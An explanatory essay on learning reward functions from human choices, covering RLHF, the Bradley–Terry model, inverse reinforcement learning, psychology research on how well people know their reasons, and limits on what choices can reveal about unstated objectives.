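# Learning reward functions from human choices when stated and unstated objectives diverge

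## How is a reward function learned from human choices, and what can it miss?

Reward learning means using people's choices to infer what they want, so that a machine can pursue it. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Chatbot companies fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, roboticists fit one to demonstrations of a task, and mapping services fit one to the routes drivers take. An optimisation procedure then searches for behaviour that scores highly.

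People choose for reasons they don't mention. They would endorse some of these reasons if asked and disown others. They also care about some things that neither their words nor their choices reveal, because they were never offered a choice that affected those things. A learned reward function can therefore reflect reasons people would disown and omit things they care about, and the optimisation then relies on that function alone.

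*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea that a single number can represent how good something is from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, to modern reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program improves at earning reward by trial and error. Its mathematics developed in control engineering, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. Applying it to human preferences assumes that preferences exist, that someone can measure all of them, and that a higher score means better behaviour. The last assumption fails whenever the score leaves out something people care about.

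### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a known reward, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss in chess. Training turns that reward into a policy, the system's rule for choosing actions or responses. Most tasks have no ready-made reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Somebody would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

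Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed behaviour, which Ng and Russell (2000) treat as optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had separately developed similar models to estimate people's preferences from their decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that these models share most of their equations with the machine-learning versions. Both fields face the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Researchers have to add assumptions to rule out such answers.

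*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published application, a reward function fitted to 110 million trips. Drivers who type a destination into a navigation app presumably want to get there fast, yet the fastest route matched the one they took only 39% of the time worldwide. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the match rate to 43%, and the learned reward raised it to about 50%. Drivers were evidently trading travel time against considerations they had not typed into the app.

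Barnes and colleagues concede that even after heavy filtering, their method learns some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer. One version of the model, which had a separate adjustable number for every stretch of road, gave a large positive reward to a gated segment in Nottingham. The map had wrongly marked the road as private, and the learned reward compensated for the error. The trips also came from people who were navigating with the app at the time, so its suggestions probably influenced some of their routes.

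### Compare, fit, optimise

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task, but Christiano and colleagues only needed people who could recognise good behaviour when they saw it. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula.

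Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to estimate the reward function from people's choices in comparisons, then trains a policy to score highly on that model. Most later work on language models follows OpenAI's version, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers composed by hired writers, which gave them a reasonable starting policy. They then collected comparisons, fitted a reward model to them and optimised the policy against it.

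An annotator is a person who compares or rates outputs to produce training data. OpenAI hired about 40 annotators, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking contains a comparison for every pair of responses, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Many developers now show annotators two responses and ask how strongly they prefer one of them. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response was preferred. He also warns that the preferred response may not be correct, because the annotator only chose it over the alternative shown.

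**Fit.** The reward model needs a rule connecting rewards, which nobody observes, to choices, which the annotators have recorded. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their rewards. For responses A and B to the same prompt:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. When two options have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. When one option's reward is higher by 1, the person chooses it with 73% probability, and when it is higher by 3, with 95% probability. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

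Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, the quantity to minimise is

loss(θ) = −average of log σ(r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is about 0.05 if the model scored the chosen option 3 points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scored the chosen option 3 points below. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the total loss, and training corrects them most strongly.

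The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention. The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one shared reward. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement was surely carelessness, and some may have come from people wanting different things, but the loss treats both the same way. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the rule slightly by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better.

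**Optimise.** The reward model now takes the place of the annotators. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The full objective contains a brake:

maximise: average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is an estimate, fitted to the kinds of response that annotators happened to compare. A policy that moves far from those kinds of response may produce some that score highly only because the estimate is wrong there. Overoptimisation means continuing to optimise the learned reward after the results people really want have started to get worse. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting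 probability of each response by exp(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A small τ therefore means stronger optimisation of the learned reward. The penalty limits this optimisation, but it cannot recover information missing from the comparisons.

Somebody also has to decide what the annotators should look for. OpenAI's annotators had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted. OpenAI hoped to capture both explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as telling the truth, and its guidelines covered both. While annotators produced the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since that was what it really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure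 fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values at large.

### Other kinds of choice

Picking between two answers is a choice in the ordinary sense. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argued that a great deal of other behaviour works the same way once one asks what else the person could have done. They call a piece of behaviour a reward-rational choice if someone can model it as an approximately reward-maximising pick from a set of options, whether or not anybody ever laid the options out. If C is the set of options, the probability of picking option c is

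P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option nearly every time. With two options and β equal to 1, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

A robot can compute the reward of a motion but not of a sentence or a button press, so the method must also translate each option into a motion the robot might make.

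| Human behaviour | Assumed options | What each option means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two motions | The two motions on display | The motion itself |
| Demonstrating a task | Every motion the person could have demonstrated | The motion itself |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The original path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | Stop and stay put, or carry on as planned |
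| Giving an instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | Any motion consistent with the words |

Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between letting it continue and making it freeze. The person preferred that it freeze, so the planned motion probably had a low reward. A cruder design that treated the off switch only as an interruption would learn nothing from it. They interpret language similarly, as a choice among the things a person could have said. A robot standing motionless obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

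This method's weak point is that it depends on knowing which options the person chose from. In a comparison, these are exactly the options the person was shown. For the other rows of the table, designers have to guess the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. For example, a robot whose designers took silence as approval would learn that its owner approved of its behavior when the owner had only left the room.

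The formula has another weakness that matters more for unstated objectives. Its parameter β accounts only for random error. If something consistently pushes a person's choices in one direction, collecting more choices will not average the effect out, and the fitting procedure will treat it as part of the reward.

### The cheapest flight

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for "the cheapest flight". Those words give the explicit objective, which is what the choosers, or those who instruct them, say the choice should be based on. Here that is price and nothing else. The traveller also dislikes sitting in airports, and so has the following utility (the economists' name for a person's own reward function):

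utility = −price/100 − 0.25 × layover hours

Each extra $100 lowers this traveller's utility by one point, and each hour of layover lowers it by a quarter of a point, so the traveller would pay $25 to avoid an hour of layover. Flight A costs $600 and has a 2-hour layover, while flight B costs $500 and has a 20-hour layover. A's utility is −6 − 0.5 = −6.5 and B's is −5 − 5 = −10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 3.5-point difference gives a probability of 0.97 that the traveller picks A.

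The layover is a tacit objective, which is a consideration that nobody has stated but that affects a person's choices or matters to them. It is also a tacit value, because the traveller would endorse it if someone pointed it out. A tacit bias is an unstated influence on choices that the person would instead disown.

In experiments too, people often leave most of the objective out of their requests. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking game in which one player had a secret reward function over eight features of a flight, such as price and carrier. That player had to steer a partner towards the right bookings by text, typically with messages such as "one stop that is short". Even players who tried to describe everything they wanted left it unclear how much of one feature they would give up for another. Unlike real travellers,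 these players had their preferences written out in front of them.

What the assistant learns about the traveller depends on which comparisons its developer collected. Suppose both flights in every training pair had the same layover. The layover terms cancel when the fitting procedure subtracts one reward from the other, so any layover weight fits the choices equally well, whether it is −0.25, zero, or a positive number that rewards long waits. Collecting more pairs of this kind would not narrow the possibilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state the general rule in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey: comparisons can determine only the parts of a reward function that affect reward differences. Only those parts are identifiable, meaning that enough data of the available kind could determine them.

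The data never show how the traveller values layovers, so a fitting procedure that starts the layover weight at zero, or that penalises large weights, will leave it at zero. The fitted reward is then −price/100. It gives A −6 and B −5, and predicts that the traveller will pick A with probability 0.27. Optimising this reward makes the problem worse. If the assistant starts out indifferent between the flights, it books B 73% of the time with a KL penalty weight of τ = 1, and essentially always with τ = 0.1. Under the traveller's true utility, B is worse by 3.5 points, or $350. Ordinary testing would miss the fault, because the fitted reward predicts the traveller's choices on new pairs with equal layovers exactly as well as the true utility does. Checking the booking against the request would also miss it, because B is the cheapest flight.

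If the layovers also vary, the fit can recover the layover weight of −0.25. But suppose the traveller has a bad habit of favouring whichever flight is listed first, as if its position added 0.5 to the reward. Between two identical flights, the traveller picks the first one 62% of the time. The traveller would disown this habit, since nobody thinks being listed first improves a flight. But if the records include list position, the model learns a weight of +0.5 for it, just as it learned the weights for price and waiting. This bonus is worth $50. If a $540 flight is listed above a $500 flight with the same layover, the fitted reward is −4.9 for the first and −5.0 for the second, so the assistant books the more expensive one.

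More data of the same kind makes the estimate of this bias more precise but does not remove it. The comparisons also don't identify it as a bias. The −0.25 and the +0.5 are both unstated and both affect choices. They differ in how the traveller would react to seeing them written down, and the training set doesn't record that reaction. Lambert makes a related point about language models, that annotators favour flattery and long answers for reasons that often lie outside the written labelling criteria. This is a different sort of gap, because the data do reveal the bias, but the model learns it as if it were a value.

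Without the list bias, the learned reward matches the traveller's utility, so the assistant books A, at $600, for a person who asked for the cheapest flight. Perhaps "cheapest" meant "cheapest that isn't miserable", and the assistant has done well. Or perhaps the traveller is trying to save money but keeps giving in to comfort, and asked for the cheapest flight so that somebody else would stop them from paying for it. In that case the dislike of layovers is closer to a tacit bias, and B was the right booking. Both explanations fit the same choices, 97 out of 100 in favour of A, so no amount of fitting can determine whether the assistant should follow the stated aim or the choices that contradict it.

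## How well do people know and state what drives their choices?

The simplest way to find out what the traveller wants is to ask. If the traveller can say "I'd pay about $25 to avoid an hour in an airport", the assistant learns the layover weight without having to infer it from bookings. But asking works only if people know what drives their choices and can put it into words. Experiments going back half a century have found people failing at one or the other, though less badly than psychologists once thought.

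### Plausible reasons

The classic demonstration is a consumer survey in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked outright whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it. The traveller who favours whichever flight is listed first has a similar habit, but favours the first option instead of the last.

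Nisbett and Wilson discovered by accident that a garment's place on a table affected shoppers' choices, after failing to influence them with the garments' smell. They propose that people explain a choice by working out what could sensibly have caused it, much as a bystander would, rather than by consulting a record of the decision. People therefore identify the real cause when it is both noticeable and plausible, and miss it when it seems absurd. They rule out a garment's place on the table because they can't see how it would affect the garment's quality.

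The same habit also leads people to report influences that did not affect them. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson also proposed testing for real self-knowledge by checking whether people describe their own reasons better than an outsider could guess them. In one experiment, people judged another person's intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility after researchers varied several facts about that person. Their reports of which facts had mattered correlated 0.94 with the true effects for intelligence, but between −0.31 and 0.14 for the other three traits. For each trait, observers given only a bare description of the facts guessed the effects about as accurately as the participants reported them. So even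 the accurate reports about intelligence may have come from common knowledge.

These studies weren't a fair sample of everyday choices. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions about what would sway people were no better than their subjects' reports. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That objection may defend introspection, but it does little for reward learning, because a reward model fitted to the shoppers' choices would assign higher reward to the right-hand side of the table whatever the shoppers had observed in themselves.

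### Stated and fitted weights

A second line of research asks people how much each consideration counted. Researchers show a clinical psychologist many sets of test scores, or a stockbroker many companies described by the same few indicators, and record a judgement on each. They then use regression to estimate how much weight the expert gave each score or indicator, and compare the estimates with the weights the expert claims to use. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and concluded that people had poor insight into their own weights, with serious discrepancies wherever a comparison was possible.

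Nisbett and Wilson accepted that verdict but were more struck that almost all of these studies had found at least some agreement. They attributed the agreement to training. Clinicians and brokers learn explicit rules about what should count, and can recite them without introspection. A broker's stated weights might describe another broker's choices just as well.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran that check with ordinary people and found much closer agreement. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as the size of a rental home and the quality of its kitchen, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in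 a second, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

The researchers then showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The observers still did worse than the participants, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is evidence that people have the private knowledge Nisbett and Wilson doubted. The result would also have surprised most decision scientists, since 147 of them predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies.

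Morris and colleagues think older research underestimated people's self-knowledge, partly because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of their participants did this. The others took shortcuts, and people were worse at describing these, with between 35% and 47% correctly identifying their overall method, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, predicted who would do well.

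The two sets of results can be reconciled. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, showed them nine labelled attributes, all respectable reasons for renting a home, and later asked about those nine. A person could describe those weights accurately without knowing that they also favour whatever appears on the right. The traveller could probably put a fair price on layovers if asked about them, but would probably deny the list habit, as the shoppers did.

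### Explaining a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People objected at once in 13% of the 354 swapped trials. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no more than 26%.

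Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped face had. Others described the original, such as by praising a smile when the swapped face was solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. They secretly switched samples, and people caught no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was replaced with bitter grapefruit.

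Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when the response they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public preference dataset. For four of the pairs, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the rejected response, labeled as the one they had selected. Annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator had chosen a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected response, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

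The 91% depends on a strict definition of noticing. Wu had language models code the justifications and counted a detection only if the annotator explicitly said the wrong response was on the screen. Annotators who noticed a swap but didn't say so were therefore counted as not noticing. 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, though they never objected during the task.

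Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that much of choice blindness comes from people noticing a swap but not mentioning it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which swapped their choice eight times. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, people identified about five in six of the swaps they had let pass, with few false alarms. Some may have worked this out in hindsight, by looking for pairs where they liked the other picture better. But their pupils had also widened at the time of the swaps, as pupils do when something is surprising. People said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, the computer had made a mistake, or the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

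This is good evidence that people know what they chose more often than the early studies suggested. It is weaker evidence that their explanations are reliable. Of the ten people who never objected, eight said they had gone along with the wrong picture and given reasons for choosing it. They knew it was the wrong picture but justified the choice because the experimenter had asked them to.

Wu argues that for RLHF it doesn't matter whether annotators missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing, because the data is corrupted either way, and then tests how reward models cope with flipped labels. That step is too quick, because the swap came after annotators had clicked, when an ordinary labelling tool would already have stored the right choice. The experiment casts doubt on annotators' written explanations rather than their labels. A developer who asks annotators to explain their choices,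 hoping to learn what moved them, may collect fluent reasons from people who would have defended the other answer just as fluently.

### Showing against telling

People explain a choice after making it. Someone who uses an AI agent has the harder task of describing their preferences in advance, well enough to cover decisions they haven't seen. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) measures how much of people's preferences these descriptions miss, starting from the same worry about a "cheapest" flight with a terrible layover.

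The 267 subjects each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. While they could still view these choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They then made 13 new, similar choices. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received only a subject's first 13 choices, another received only the instructions, and both predicted the new choices. The agents' picks could determine the subject's bonus, so subjects had a financial incentive to write good instructions.

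| What the agent knew about the subject | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is less than half a question out of 13, so it doesn't show that instructions are useless. The gap looks bigger when compared with the baseline in the first row. Many of the questions had an answer that most people would give, and an agent that knew nothing about the subject already got 65%. Choices added nine points to that, and instructions added six. Two choices were enough to match the average set of instructions, as long as they came from the harder questions or from those designed to expose inconsistencies.

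Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, because the AI-written instructions nearly closed the gap. These averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the ones people wrote, and used the term "expected value" where people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. Language can therefore convey the information, but it is less clear whether the subjects had it themselves, since the AI extracted it from their choices. The result also depends on which AI writes the instructions. Those written by GPT-5.4 scored 71% when GPT-5.4 followed them, no better than the instructions people had written for themselves.

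Subjects varied a lot around these averages. Choices predicted better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the remaining 27%. When Ellis and Huang asked subjects in advance which agent should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is statistically no better than chance. This must be partly luck, because with 13 questions per person, a single answer can decide which agent comes out ahead, and nobody could have foreseen that.

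Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke a basic rule of rational choice, in a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. One set of questions worked like this. The first asked subjects to choose between a smaller prize for certain and an 80% chance of a larger one. The second cut both probabilities to a quarter, which made it a 25% chance of the smaller prize against a 20% chance of the larger. Many people take the certain prize in the first question and go for the larger prize in the second. If u is the value a person puts on each prize, and winning nothing is worth zero, the two answers imply

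u(smaller) > 0.8 × u(larger)

0.25 × u(smaller) < 0.2 × u(larger)

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives u(smaller) < 0.8 × u(larger), which contradicts the first. No reward function that assigns values to prizes and weights them by their probabilities can produce both answers. Subjects could show up to four such reversals. Among those who showed none, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by only 2.6.

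Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. They may be right, but the study scores both agents on whether they predict what a person will choose, so an agent gets credit even for reproducing a mistake. Someone might write "go for the better average payout" and then choose a guaranteed prize instead. The instructions will score badly even if they better describe what this person wants. The preference for certainty could be a tacit value or a tacit bias, and learning it raises an agent's match rate either way. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, and leave such cases for later work.

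Current models differ in how they resolve such conflicts. When the agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

### Answers with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that annotators often don't. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same policy question, months apart, had a correlation close to zero. These people had no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds, based on what produces them and how stable they are when the question is repeated.

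| Kind of response | What lies behind it | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the task demanded an answer | The same question on another day gets a very different answer |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | New wording with the same meaning gets a different answer |
| Measurement artefact | A misread task, or a different understanding of a word like "helpful" | Misreading produces illogical answers to clear-cut questions; a different understanding produces no inconsistency |
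| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though it may be a weak one | The answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's behaviour and related views |

Developers can also check an annotator's consistency by reversing the order of the options and by comparing the annotator's answers across several questions about the same value. No consistency check will detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while colleagues take it to mean "emotionally supportive", because that annotator has a stable preference about something other than what the developer meant to measure. Detecting this requires comparing groups of annotators or interviewing them.

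Ghafouri and colleagues applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later scored the same answer at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases and depend partly on the researchers' own view of which exchanges could support a preference at all.

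To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Among requests that differed only in phrasing, 71% of the paired ratings fell within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed this difference to the wording, although the annotator could equally have misclicked.

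In PluriHarms, errors like these did not cancel out across annotators. The less consistent half rated requests as less harmful by about 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The usual model of annotator disagreement, random error around a shared reward, does not allow for this link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown, however, that a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

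Passing these tests does not show that a preference is genuine, because a bias can also be stable. The shoppers' bias toward stockings on the right would probably persist if the question were repeated or reworded, and only rearranging the stockings would reveal it. An annotator who always prefers the more flattering answer would pass every check. Failing a check is more informative, since it suggests that there was no settled objective, stated or unstated, for the reward model to learn.

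### Two questions to ask about an influence

People's choices are usually better evidence of what influenced a decision than their own accounts are, as long as the choices stay consistent when someone repeats, rewords and reorders the question. Whether those influences should have mattered is a separate question. People's accounts add some evidence when the questioner names a consideration and it is a respectable one, as with the rental homes. But if nobody mentions a consideration, that is very weak evidence that it had no influence.

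Choices don't show whether people regard what influenced them as a reason to choose. People can give useful evidence about this even when they are wrong about what influenced them. The shoppers wrongly denied that position had affected them, but their worried glances made it fairly plain that they didn't regard position as a reason to prefer a stocking. That judgement separates a tacit bias from a tacit value. An explanation of one particular choice is weaker evidence, because people will defend a choice they never made.

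## What can choices reveal about an objective nobody states?

The booking assistant didn't learn that the traveller disliked layovers because the two flights in every pair it learned from had equal layovers. A better mix of flights fixed the problem. Collecting more choices of the same kind won't close other gaps in what a system learns. These gaps come from not knowing how people turn their wishes into choices, from what people fail to notice or never get to see, and from mixing different people's choices together.

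### Wanting and planning

Behaviour depends on what people want and how they pursue it, both of which are unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair of functions. The reward function R represents everything the person wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it captures the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

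To set aside ordinary lack of data, they suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Even this observer can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function R can be paired with a planner p that ignores R and always outputs π. Then p(R) = π, so the pair fits everything the observer knows. However the observer acts, some reward function fits all the evidence and makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

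That proof can look like a trick, since nobody believes people have such planners. The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit, doesn't help here, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and books flights out of habit |
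| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wanted every booking exactly as made, including those that followed list order |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates every booking and unfailingly picks the worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so any pair that fits the behaviour also describes it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three pairs in the table adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so all three are close to the minimum.

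The sensible pair, with the person's real desires and real biases, is probably longer. It has to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. This step is argued rather than proved, and it relies on the fact that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational.

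A second result doesn't need that step. If the sensible pair's reward function is multiplied by −1 and the planner flips the sign back before it plans, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. A programming language in which the true pair has a one-letter name would avoid the problem, but inventing one would require already knowing the true pair.

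Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but each explains her choice. Knowing how she reached the decision would show which one she has. Watching her play other hands, such as one where she already knows Bob's cards, might also show this, but only to an observer who assumes that she pursues her aims sensibly.

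People often agree when they interpret one another's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. For the traveller, it might be enough to assume that a flight's place in a list is never a reason to prefer it. That assumption assigns the +0.5 for being listed first to the planner and leaves the −0.25 for each hour of layover in the reward function.

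Researchers have also built a particular bias, such as shortsightedness, into the planner and inferred its strength together with the preferences. Others have tried to learn the biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the best-known attempt, by Shah and colleagues in 2019, learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Both approaches rule out many reward functions, but they rely on assumptions that the choices alone can't confirm, such as which biases to look for or that people are nearly rational.

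The Bradley–Terry model is also an assumption of this kind. It fixes the planner in advance by treating every choice of the worse option as a random error. Nobody thinks this is exactly right, so the important question is how inaccurate the assumption can be before it distorts the learned reward.

### Harmless and harmful errors about the chooser

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far real behaviour can depart from an assumed model of the chooser before the inferred reward function leads to different decisions. The assumption that people always act optimally allows for no departure at all, because a learner that makes it must interpret every mistake as a preference.

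The assumption of noisy choice does better. If the learner assumes that β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option, is twice its true value, it infers rewards half as large as the real ones. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, though the scale still matters to a developer who weighs the reward against a KL penalty. A wrong β is the only error that preserves the whole ranking. The learner can still find the best policy under any other pattern of errors, as long as people take every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, choose the best action more often than any other.

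The traveller's list habit sometimes breaks this condition. The habit is worth $50, so the traveller usually picks a flight listed first over an otherwise identical one that is less than $50 cheaper. If the other flight is more than $50 cheaper, the traveller usually picks it, and the bias does no harm to the choice of flight. By this standard, a tacit bias becomes dangerous when it is strong enough to change which option people usually pick.

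Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even if the model of the chooser is perfect. Skalse and Abate show that, under noisy choice, behaviour determines the reward function up to two kinds of change. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a standby ticket has a 50% chance of a seat. A traveller who values getting the seat at 4 and missing it at 0 expects 2 from the ticket, and so does one who values getting the seat at 0 and missing it at 4. Both travellers will be equally likely to choose the ticket over a guaranteed alternative worth 1.

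The other kind of change pays a reward early and takes it back later. If Φ(s) is any number attached to each situation s, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later, then the new reward for moving from s to s′ is

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Say γ is 0.9 and Φ is 100 for an airport lounge and 0 elsewhere. The new reward function adds 90 for entering the lounge and subtracts 100 for leaving. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 90 at the moment of entry. The visit nets zero, so nobody's behaviour could reveal that the lounge has these rewards.

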